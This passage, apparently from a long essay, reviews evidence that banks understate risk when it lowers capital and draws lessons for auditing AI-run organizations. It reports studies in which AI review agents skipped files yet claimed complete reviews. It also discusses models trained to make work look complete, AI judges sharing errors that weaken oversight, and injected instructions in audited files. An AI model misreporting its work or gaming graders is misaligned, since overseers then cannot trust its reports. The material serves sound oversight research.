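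Sizova also worked out how large a penalty has to be. In this theory, a bank knows its true chance of failure, w, and reports some other figure, v. It must hold capital K(v), and it pays a penalty T(v) if its investment fails. A bank that is indifferent to risk maximizes

1 − K(v) − w × T(v)

A bank reports its risk honestly if, at the honest figure, the capital it would save by reporting slightly less risk equals the expected increase in the penalty. If failures are rare, the penalty must therefore be large. A smaller penalty is enough for risk-averse banks, and Sizova concluded that actual penalties suit banks more risk-averse than the ones studied. After US trading rules changed in 2013, underreporting by US banks rose by 50% and the risk they reported fell by 35%.

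### Several banks rating one borrower

Banks' risk estimates are harder to test for loans than for trading. If more borrowers default than a bank predicted, the cause may be a weak economy, and if one bank's estimates are lower than another's, its borrowers may be safer.

Comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower avoids both problems. In a syndicated loan, a group of banks lends to one company under a common contract. Each bank makes its own estimate of the company's probability of default (PD), but they are all estimating the same quantity because the company either defaults or doesn't. A recession or a fraud at the company affects all of them equally. Researchers can compare the estimates without knowing the true PD or waiting for a default.

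Suppose that four banks estimate one borrower's probability of default at 1.0%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 0.6%. The fourth bank's estimate is 0.35 percentage points below the average of 0.95%. This gap alone does not prove that the bank is understating risk, because it may know the company best. If the bank is below the average in most of its syndicates, superior knowledge becomes a less plausible explanation, since better information should sometimes raise its estimate. If the gap widens whenever the bank's capital falls, the most likely explanation is that it wants a lower capital requirement.

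Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), found that within loan syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The link remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. It was stronger for large and risky loans, which tie up more capital, and for opaque loans, which leave more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that the estimates contained less information. An earlier version of the paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, put the difference in probability of default across whole portfolios at up to one percentage point.

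Comparing banks' risk estimates for the same companies measures only relative bias, because banks that use the same flawed credit data can agree and all be wrong. To find out whether the estimates are too low in absolute terms, researchers need to compare them with actual defaults. Companies that borrow from several banks also tend to be large, so the results may not apply to mortgages or small firms.

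### German loans and the defaults that followed

From 2007, large German banks could calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of borrowers' probability of default (PD), but they had to switch one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, PDs therefore determined the capital required for some of a bank's loans but not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied 45 of these banks from 2008 to 2012 in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021, later published in the *Journal of Finance*), using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

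In portfolios already under the new rules, the average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of loans defaulted each year. In portfolios that had not yet moved to the new rules, the average PD was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of loans defaulted each year. The same banks, in the same economy, underestimated defaults when their estimates affected capital, but their estimates were about right or slightly too high when they had no effect on it.

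The paper then compares loans to the same company in the same year:

log PD = company-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × D + loan controls + error

D is 1 if the PD determines capital and 0 if it does not. The company-year effect absorbs everything about the borrower that is common to all its lenders, and the bank-year effect absorbs a bank's general optimism. δ measures the remaining difference between PDs that determine capital and those that do not. For example, suppose bank A gives a company a PD of 1.5% in an approved portfolio, and bank B gives it 2.0% in one awaiting approval. Bank A's general optimism could explain the gap, but not if both banks give 3.0% to a second company whose loans are in portfolios awaiting approval at both. In the German data, PDs that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

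The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the formula, a small cut in a low PD reduces the requirement by much more than the same cut in a high one. Behn and colleagues divided the loans in approved portfolios into four groups of equal size:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, from reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
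|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough estimate, using actual default rates would have raised the capital these banks needed for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Less capitalized banks again gave the same company a lower probability of default in the same year than better capitalized banks did.

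A bank had to use one of these models internally for at least three years before it could apply for approval. Supervisors then examined the model, and the bank had to validate it every year and correct it if defaults did not match the model's estimates. The study is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of validated models, which performed badly in it.

Part of the explanation may be that each validator had too little data. In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. At that rate, if defaults were independent, a validator with 200 such loans would see two or more defaults, enough for a clear warning, in only about 29% of years. Behn and colleagues had almost 60,000 annual loan records in this group, from many banks. Supervisors could have pooled the data in the same way, but they assessed the models one at a time.

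The interest rate on each loan gave validators evidence of risk that supervisors lacked. Banks charged an average of 8.8% in approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others, and even the same company in the same year was charged more in approved portfolios. Lending officers apparently saw risk that the PD did not reflect. The interest rates are estimates for a small part of the sample, and they also depend on competition. Still, a validator could rank a bank's loans by PD and by interest rate and investigate those whose two rankings differ.

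Banks' PDs could also be too low without deliberate manipulation, because the bank with the lowest estimate is likely to win the loan. Suppose that five banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4%, and the true PD is 1.0%. The first bank offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the register records 0.6%. Each bank's estimates can be right on average across all applicants but too low for the loans it makes. This probably happened to some extent, because loans made in the year after the reform had larger errors than loans made in the year before, while PDs on existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules. However, these banks charged more, whereas a bank that believed its own low estimates would have had reason to charge less.

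The models in approved portfolios were slightly better at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers, so a validator who tested only how well they ranked borrowers by risk would have passed them.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

These studies evaluate models but not the people who checked them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) comes closer to addressing the checkers' independence. It covers 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and builds an index of how strong and independent each group's risk function was.

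The index combines six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the position's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method, and are set so that the index captures as much of the six facts' shared variation as possible.

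Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005–06 had about 11% lower risk by this measure in 2007–08, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. When they compared each bank with itself over 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was followed by a 13% fall in the measure the next year, roughly from 4.7% to 4.1%.

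A cautious bank may well both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case its lower risk comes from its caution rather than from the officer. There is some evidence for this, since banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for its culture only if that culture stays the same. A new chief executive, for example, might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. The paper's further tests suggest that such changes cannot explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

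Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for the largest banks holding disproportionately many of them.

The index is a very indirect measure of validation. It records a risk officer's rank and pay, but not whether anyone recalculated a spreadsheet like the one behind JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model. The finding makes it more plausible that influence matters, as supervisors have long assumed, but it doesn't show that a separate validator finds more errors than a colleague of the developer would.

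### A test that would isolate validation

The evidence of bias is fairly consistent. Three studies, using data on trading losses, syndicated loans and German company loans, all found lower risk estimates at banks with less capital. Validation did not prevent this bias, but it may have kept it from being worse. It is unknown whether it did, because none of the studies included similar unvalidated models for comparison.

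The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, does little to fill that gap. Average breaches in Begley and colleagues' sample fell from 1.52 a quarter in 2007–09 to 0.15 in 2010–13. It is unclear how much of this fall was due to the guidance, because markets calmed down at about the time it appeared, and breaches were rarer still in 2002–06, before it existed. The guidance also applied at once to all the banks the Federal Reserve supervised, so there was no similar group of US banks without it to compare them with.

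A better test would introduce validation in stages. Germany's gradual approval of models shows how much researchers can learn from a staggered start, but there the order depended on which models were ready. A supervisor, or a few large banks together, could draw lots instead. Half of a set of comparable models would get a full independent validation this year and the other half would wait. The effect is

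(change in error of validated models) − (change in error of waiting models)

If the average gap between predicted and actual default rates falls from 0.8 to 0.5 percentage points in the first group and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the second, validation removed 0.2 points. A recession would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. If changes in the gap typically vary by 0.6 points from model to model, the test needs about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect. Many banks have more than 100 models, so a few banks would be enough. The 2026 guidance makes the test easier to run because US banks no longer have to review every model every year.

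This would measure the value of validation but not of separating the validator from the developer, because any competent person who spends six weeks on a model may improve it. To measure the value of separation, the bank would also have to assign some models at random to a colleague of the developer and others to a validator in another department, with the same time, data and access.

Testing reviewers with planted mistakes would give a faster answer. A small team could copy real models, insert known mistakes into some of the copies and send them all for review without saying which ones were altered. If separate validators found 70 of 100 mistakes and developers' colleagues found 50 of another 100, the gap would be about three standard errors. Half the mistakes should understate risk and half should overstate it. If colleagues miss mainly the mistakes that understate risk and separate validators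 miss both kinds equally, incentives are the likely reason. If both groups miss the same mistakes, the reason is more likely to be shared training or the difficulty of finding them.

The catch rate would probably overstate how well validators find errors, since the people who plant the errors may overlook the same kinds of problem as the validators. Planted errors also can't be used to test whether the bank would repair a real fault. The staggered test does cover repair, because an unrepaired model stays inaccurate however good the validator's report was.

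## What the bank record implies for checking AI-run organizations

Developers and validators in banks have both started to use language models, and agents built on them, which can write a credit model's code, draft its documentation and run tests on it. In the Bank of England's survey, outside vendors supplied more than half of firms' most important AI systems, so the same vendor's model can easily be used both to build a credit model and to validate it. An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems do most of the work and write most of the reports that people rely on. One vendor's model would normally do both the work and the checking there unless someone prevented it.

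Banks are still at an early stage of using AI in model validation. *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article about model risk management, quotes Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK. Her team had software that gathered the material for a validation and drafted a first report with the data to examine and the tests to run, but it was only starting to consider where AI could help. She warned against using exactly the same tools everywhere, since a bank would not have one analyst do both the first-line and the second-line work.

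The commercial case for automation is speed. In the same article, Carlos Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey puts the gain from conventional automation at 20–30% for many banks, while McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* puts it at 30–50%. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, and neither figure shows whether the faster validations found as many faults.

### Trials of AI agents as validators

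In an early trial, three researchers at the US lender Discover Financial Services built two teams of AI agents (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025, *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*). One team prepared data, trained a model and documented it. The other checked the documentation against a modeling guide, rebuilt the model to see whether the results matched, reviewed its conceptual soundness and tested it on altered inputs. A person assigned the tasks.

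In the validation team's tests, 97.6% of the transactions that a card fraud model flagged in its original data were fraudulent. After an agent shifted the input values, the figure fell to 54.1%. The accuracy of a credit risk model fell from 93.4% to 79.1% in the same kind of test.

But the two teams were hardly separate. The language model DeepSeek-R1 both wrote and checked the modeling team's documentation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo both trained the models and rebuilt them. Okpala and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and found them consistent, but they didn't report testing the system with planted errors, so the trial doesn't show what share of errors the checking team would catch.

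A model for approving credit cards scored about 99.9% on every measure, and one of its most influential inputs was whether the applicant had a work phone. Scores this high often mean that the answer has leaked into the inputs, or that almost all the cases have the same answer. Okpala and colleagues should have been more suspicious of the result, but they took the model's stability when its inputs were altered as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

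Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, objects that the Discover trial never compared its validation agents with ordinary automated tests. The paper proposes running a fixed set of such tests first and crediting the agent only with faults they did not report. It demonstrates this on six versions of an invented credit scorecard with five planted faults, three of which the tests report. In one of the other two cases, the developer's note describes the model's predictions as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against 20 expected. A scripted response that only repeats the tests' findings scores three out of five when all faults count, but zero out of two when only the faults the tests did not report count.

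This test could measure an agent's contribution, but no real agent has taken it yet. Suppose an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and the bank uses it for 20 validations. If staff time costs $150 an hour, then by the paper's cost formula the agent has to save more than 34 hours per validation to pay for itself, not counting time that ordinary automation would have saved anyway.

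In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) ran a software trial with real agents and planted faults. One AI agent, the builder, wrote programs for three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. AI verifiers that had not seen the builder's conversation then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. Sion and April ran every set of tests on 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and tests by a verifier running the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 95.4%.

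The builder's own programs contained no errors that the researchers' tests could find. The gaps in its tests were mostly subtle features that it had programmed correctly but never tested. The verifier started from the specification and carried over no assumptions about what needed testing, which was apparently enough to find many of the gaps. This is good evidence that separation can help even when the same model does both jobs. However, the programs were small, their specifications were precise, and one of the three services showed no difference. A bank's validator also has to judge things that no specification settles, such as whether future borrowers will resemble past ones.

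### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

A new session of the same model cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. The obvious precaution is to use another vendor's model as the reviewer, but how much this helps depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same cases.

In Sion and April's trial, the precaution did not help. A verifier running GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did, and it caught no fault more often than the Claude verifier did. But they tried only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester.

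*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured shared errors directly, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

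Shared errors affect a model that grades other models. Suppose that the grader and the model it grades are wrong on the same 15 questions out of 100. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the grader marks nine wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It found that AI judges favored models similar to themselves and that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

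Random choice is a generous baseline, because people also fall for the most tempting wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, includes a human comparison. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for instance whether one followed from the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

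k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With an r of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of extra models with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. Across three sets of sentences, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes and human annotators 4.0 to 5.8. People share errors too, but these models shared more.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a wider gap for forecasts: it finds an error correlation of 0.77 among three older models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from an earlier study and forecasters who all give an event a 70% chance will be wrong together if it does not happen.

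Newer models are more accurate, and their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels on 400 pairs. The open models in the table are small, and anyone can download them.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
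|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from three different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong labels may account for part of this. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge was truly wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the others, the measured correlation would still be about 0.33. Judges with 92% accuracy make only about 32 apparent errors in 400 pairs, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect on the correlation.

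Adding a weaker model as a check gives more independence but also more false alarms. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, a second leading model from another company would repeat about 48% of the first model's errors, and a small open model would repeat about 43%. But the small open model would also disagree with about a third of the first model's correct choices, compared with about 6% for the second leading model. Someone would then have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

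Voting does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting doesn't identify which one. Using a different type of AI judge does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models" sold for grading, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

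Some evidence from work closer to validation points the other way. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models look for faults in a set of science tasks used to test AI agents. The makers of the tasks had confirmed 12 defects. The models differed in which kinds of defect they were good at finding. A reviewer that searches a long document has many chances to notice something another missed, while a multiple-choice question allows only one answer. Shared errors may therefore do less damage in fault-finding than in grading, though 12 defects are too few to establish that.

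Errors can also become more correlated while overall results improve. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI removes independent errors faster than shared ones. In an invented example, all models share an error in 2% of cases, and each makes an independent error in 8% of the rest. One model is then wrong in 9.8% of cases, and a second catches 73% of those errors. If progress cuts the shared errors to 1.5% and the independent ones to 0.5%, one model is wrong in only 2.0% of cases, but a second catches just 25% of those errors. Fewer errors get through than before, but the second model's agreement is much weaker evidence that the first is right.

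### For and against the bank template

Several writers think that bank practice transfers well to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes model risk management as a discipline for any setting where an institution delegates important decisions to a model and bears the consequences of its errors. That description fits an AI-run organization. IBM argues in a white paper that banks should apply the existing framework more strictly and continuously to AI agents, not create a new one. IBM sells AI systems and advice to banks, so it gains if they feel able to adopt agents under rules they already know. Harker also thinks examiners already have suitable tools. Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi proposes that banks formally classify generative AI systems as models and validate them before use, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI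 models?*, though the evidence behind this proposal is unpublished.

The opposing view is that AI agents break the assumptions behind validation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a bank can describe a credit scorecard's inputs, calculations and outputs when it first lists the model. An agent chooses its own steps, uses outside tools, passes tasks to other agents and may act differently when given the same instruction twice. Ten steps with three options each allow 59,049 possible paths. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) adds that bank practice assumes a validated model stays stable between reviews.

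Both sides could be right, because these objections are mostly about what to test and how often, while the case for the template is mostly about who should test and what authority they need. The OCC's November framework took roughly this position for banks. Whether the bank record is a good guide depends on the conditions that made a separate check work or fail.

### Incentives

Banks had to worry about what validators stood to gain or lose. The risk managers in Berg's study, who earned a fixed salary, cut mortgage defaults by more than half. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the regulator chose and paid them. An AI reviewer has no bonus and no prospect of a better job on the trading desk, which removes the exchange of favors that Landier and colleagues described.

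The owners and managers of an AI-run organization would still gain from a clean report, and they may choose the reviewer, write its instructions and decide when to replace it. They can also run it again at almost no cost. Suppose a reviewer flags a certain fault in 60% of its runs. If the organization runs it once, the fault has a 40% chance of going unreported. If the organization runs it five times and submits only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A human validator would object to repeating the same review five times and might tell someone about the request.

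Training can also create something like a conflict of interest. A model rewarded for satisfying a grader may have learned to make its work look complete. If the reviewer and the organization's main system come from the same vendor, the bias Kim and colleagues found would tend to favor the organization.

The lesson about incentives therefore holds, but it applies to the people who control the reviewer. An outside party should choose the reviewer, pay for it and keep a record of every run. Sion and April similarly recommend that the system that builds a program should have no power to start, configure or stop the one that checks it.

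### Competence

Banks looked for validators with training and experience in building models, and small banks often could not find them. AI reviewers have wide technical knowledge, and almost any organization could afford them. Sion and April's results suggest they are already useful for finding faults in code with a clear specification.

Judging whether an approach is sound seems to be harder for AI models. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between paired proposals for AI safety research and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels on 60% of 92 pairs, a score that guessing would reach about one time in 25. People scored an estimated 77%, which is low enough to suggest that some pairs had no clear answer. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below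 it. Research proposals are very different from mortgage models, but a review of conceptual soundness also requires a judgment before any results are in.

An AI reviewer can in principle read every document, whereas a bank's validators have to sample. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do read everything. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, with few enough files for each model to hold all of them at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best record, but it opened every file in only 47% of its runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects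 about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

Human reviewers do this too, as the Federal Reserve's validators did when they left known limitations out of their reports, but the problem is easier to fix with an AI reviewer. Smyth and colleagues found the gaps by comparing the list of files with the system's log of which ones the agent had opened, and any organization could automate this comparison. The log has to come from software that the reviewer cannot edit, and it can't establish whether the reviewer understood the files it opened.

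An organization can test an AI reviewer far more thoroughly than a bank could ever test its staff. If a reviewer makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A reviewer that handles all twelve test cases correctly could still have an error rate as high as 22%, Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates, and it takes 299 correct cases to bring that limit down to 1%. Nobody could plant 299 faults in a human validator's work without being noticed, but an AI reviewer could work through them in a day. The cases must differ in substance, because 299 variations on one mistake count for little more than one case. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the organization has to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

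### Influence

Bank validators often found faults but failed to get them fixed, as at JPMorgan and the Federal Reserve. Software could do better, because it can end an approval automatically unless someone confirms the repair by a deadline. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's design, an agent may propose findings but cannot approve a model or close a finding, and a record that fails to save stays pending instead of becoming an approval.

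An automatic veto causes trouble when the reviewer raises many false alarms. Every program that Sion and April's builder finished was correct, yet a rule that blocked release after any failed test would have stopped 14 of 15 programs under the two-stage Claude verifier. The researchers' own testing software caused much of the problem by running hundreds of valid tests incorrectly. Even after they fixed it, the rule would have stopped eight of the 15. A manager who has overridden 14 false alarms will probably override the next alarm, even if it is real. Sion and April therefore want a person to see the evidence and the builder's objections before deciding. One of those objections identified the fault in the testing software.

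Who receives a reviewer's findings also matters in an AI-run organization. If the reviewer reports only to another AI system under the same management, its findings may stall, as the reports of Silicon Valley Bank's limit breaches did. A veto is credible only if the organization can manage without the system being stopped. JPMorgan, for example, still had its old value-at-risk model. An organization that has dismissed the staff who did the work before may have no alternative to a faulty system except closing, and few managers or regulators would choose closing over a doubtful report. Ahmadi Achachlouei keeps a full workflow without language models partly for this reason.

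The lesson on influence also applies to AI-run organizations, probably more strongly than it did to banks. Someone outside the organization needs the authority to restrict the system, and there has to be a tested way to keep essential work going while it is restricted.

### Access

Validators of vendor models often had only a manual and an interface to work from. An AI-run organization would have the same difficulty with its main supplier. It would probably rent its models from an AI developer, and would then have no access to their internal workings to give its auditors.

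In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. They wanted auditors to be able to examine a model's internal numbers, retrain it for testing, and see related information such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. Developers worry about leaks, but they argued that audits on secure premises, technical restrictions and legal duties could reduce that risk.

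The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internal numbers is stronger for language models than for a bank's credit model. A validator can try many combinations of inputs on a credit model with ten numerical inputs, but a language model accepts any text, so trial and error covers almost none of the possibilities. With the internal numbers, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a wrong answer, and search in that direction. Access still has limits, because a language model's billions of internal numbers are much harder to read than ordinary code.

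Outside audits of AI developers have since become a political proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, so the evaluators would have some power behind them, which bank validators often lacked. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection has some basis, since large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. But it concerns who pays and who writes the rules, and is not a reason to deny auditors access.

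Full access to an organization's own files is easier to arrange than it sounds, but it is also less reassuring, because the files can be wrong. At JPMorgan, traders misreported losses, which could have let a faulty model pass its backtest. In an AI-run organization, the same system may do a task, record it and summarize the record for the reviewer, so a single misunderstanding can appear in all three without any intent to deceive. The files can also contain text that a language model mistakes for an instruction, so the reviewer's software must treat everything the organization supplies only as evidence.

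The reviewer therefore needs records from people and firms that the organization does not control, such as its bank, customers and suppliers. Suppose the organization reports 10,000 deliveries, 1% of which never happened. A reviewer who picks 300 at random and asks the recipients has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Checking all 10,000 against the organization's own log might find none. Asking recipients works less well if they also rely on AI systems that copy the sender's records.

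### Real outcomes

The best evidence about banks' models came from later outcomes, such as whether losses exceeded value-at-risk and whether borrowers defaulted. Because defaults are hard to dispute, Behn and colleagues could show that German banks' estimates were too low. Some of an AI-run organization's reports could be checked against similar outcomes, like sales, deliveries and loan repayments. Others would be like a bank's money-laundering model, where nobody learns the true answer. If the organization reported that it handled every complaint fairly, for example, an auditor could check this only by investigating a sample of complaints from the beginning.

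Even where outcomes exist, they may arrive too late. If the vendor replaces its model every three months and a loan takes a year to go bad, every default count comes from a model no longer in use. Banks had a milder version of this problem when their portfolios changed. The auditor can reduce the problem by recording which version made each decision and running old and new versions side by side, as banks do with vendor models, but the newest version will always have the shortest record.

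The delay between making a loan and seeing missed payments is more dangerous at scale. A loan officer with a mistaken belief about risk might approve a few hundred loans before the first missed payments, while an AI system that makes 2,000 loans a day would make 60,000 in the first month. But that volume also means that an AI lender, unlike a small bank, would soon have plenty of results to test.

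An organization can get much of that advantage without the danger by limiting volume at first. Suppose an AI lender makes 50 loans a day for 60 days, and the first payment on each loan is due after 30 days. After 60 days it has made 3,000 loans, and about 1,500 of them have had a payment fall due. If the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will miss that payment, the lender should see 45 missed payments. If the true rate is 5%, it will see about 75, which is 4.5 standard errors more than predicted if borrowers miss payments independently. Without the limit, it would have made 120,000 loans by then. The limit delays the owners' growth by two months, so they are unlikely to adopt it unless a regulator, an insurer or an investor insists.
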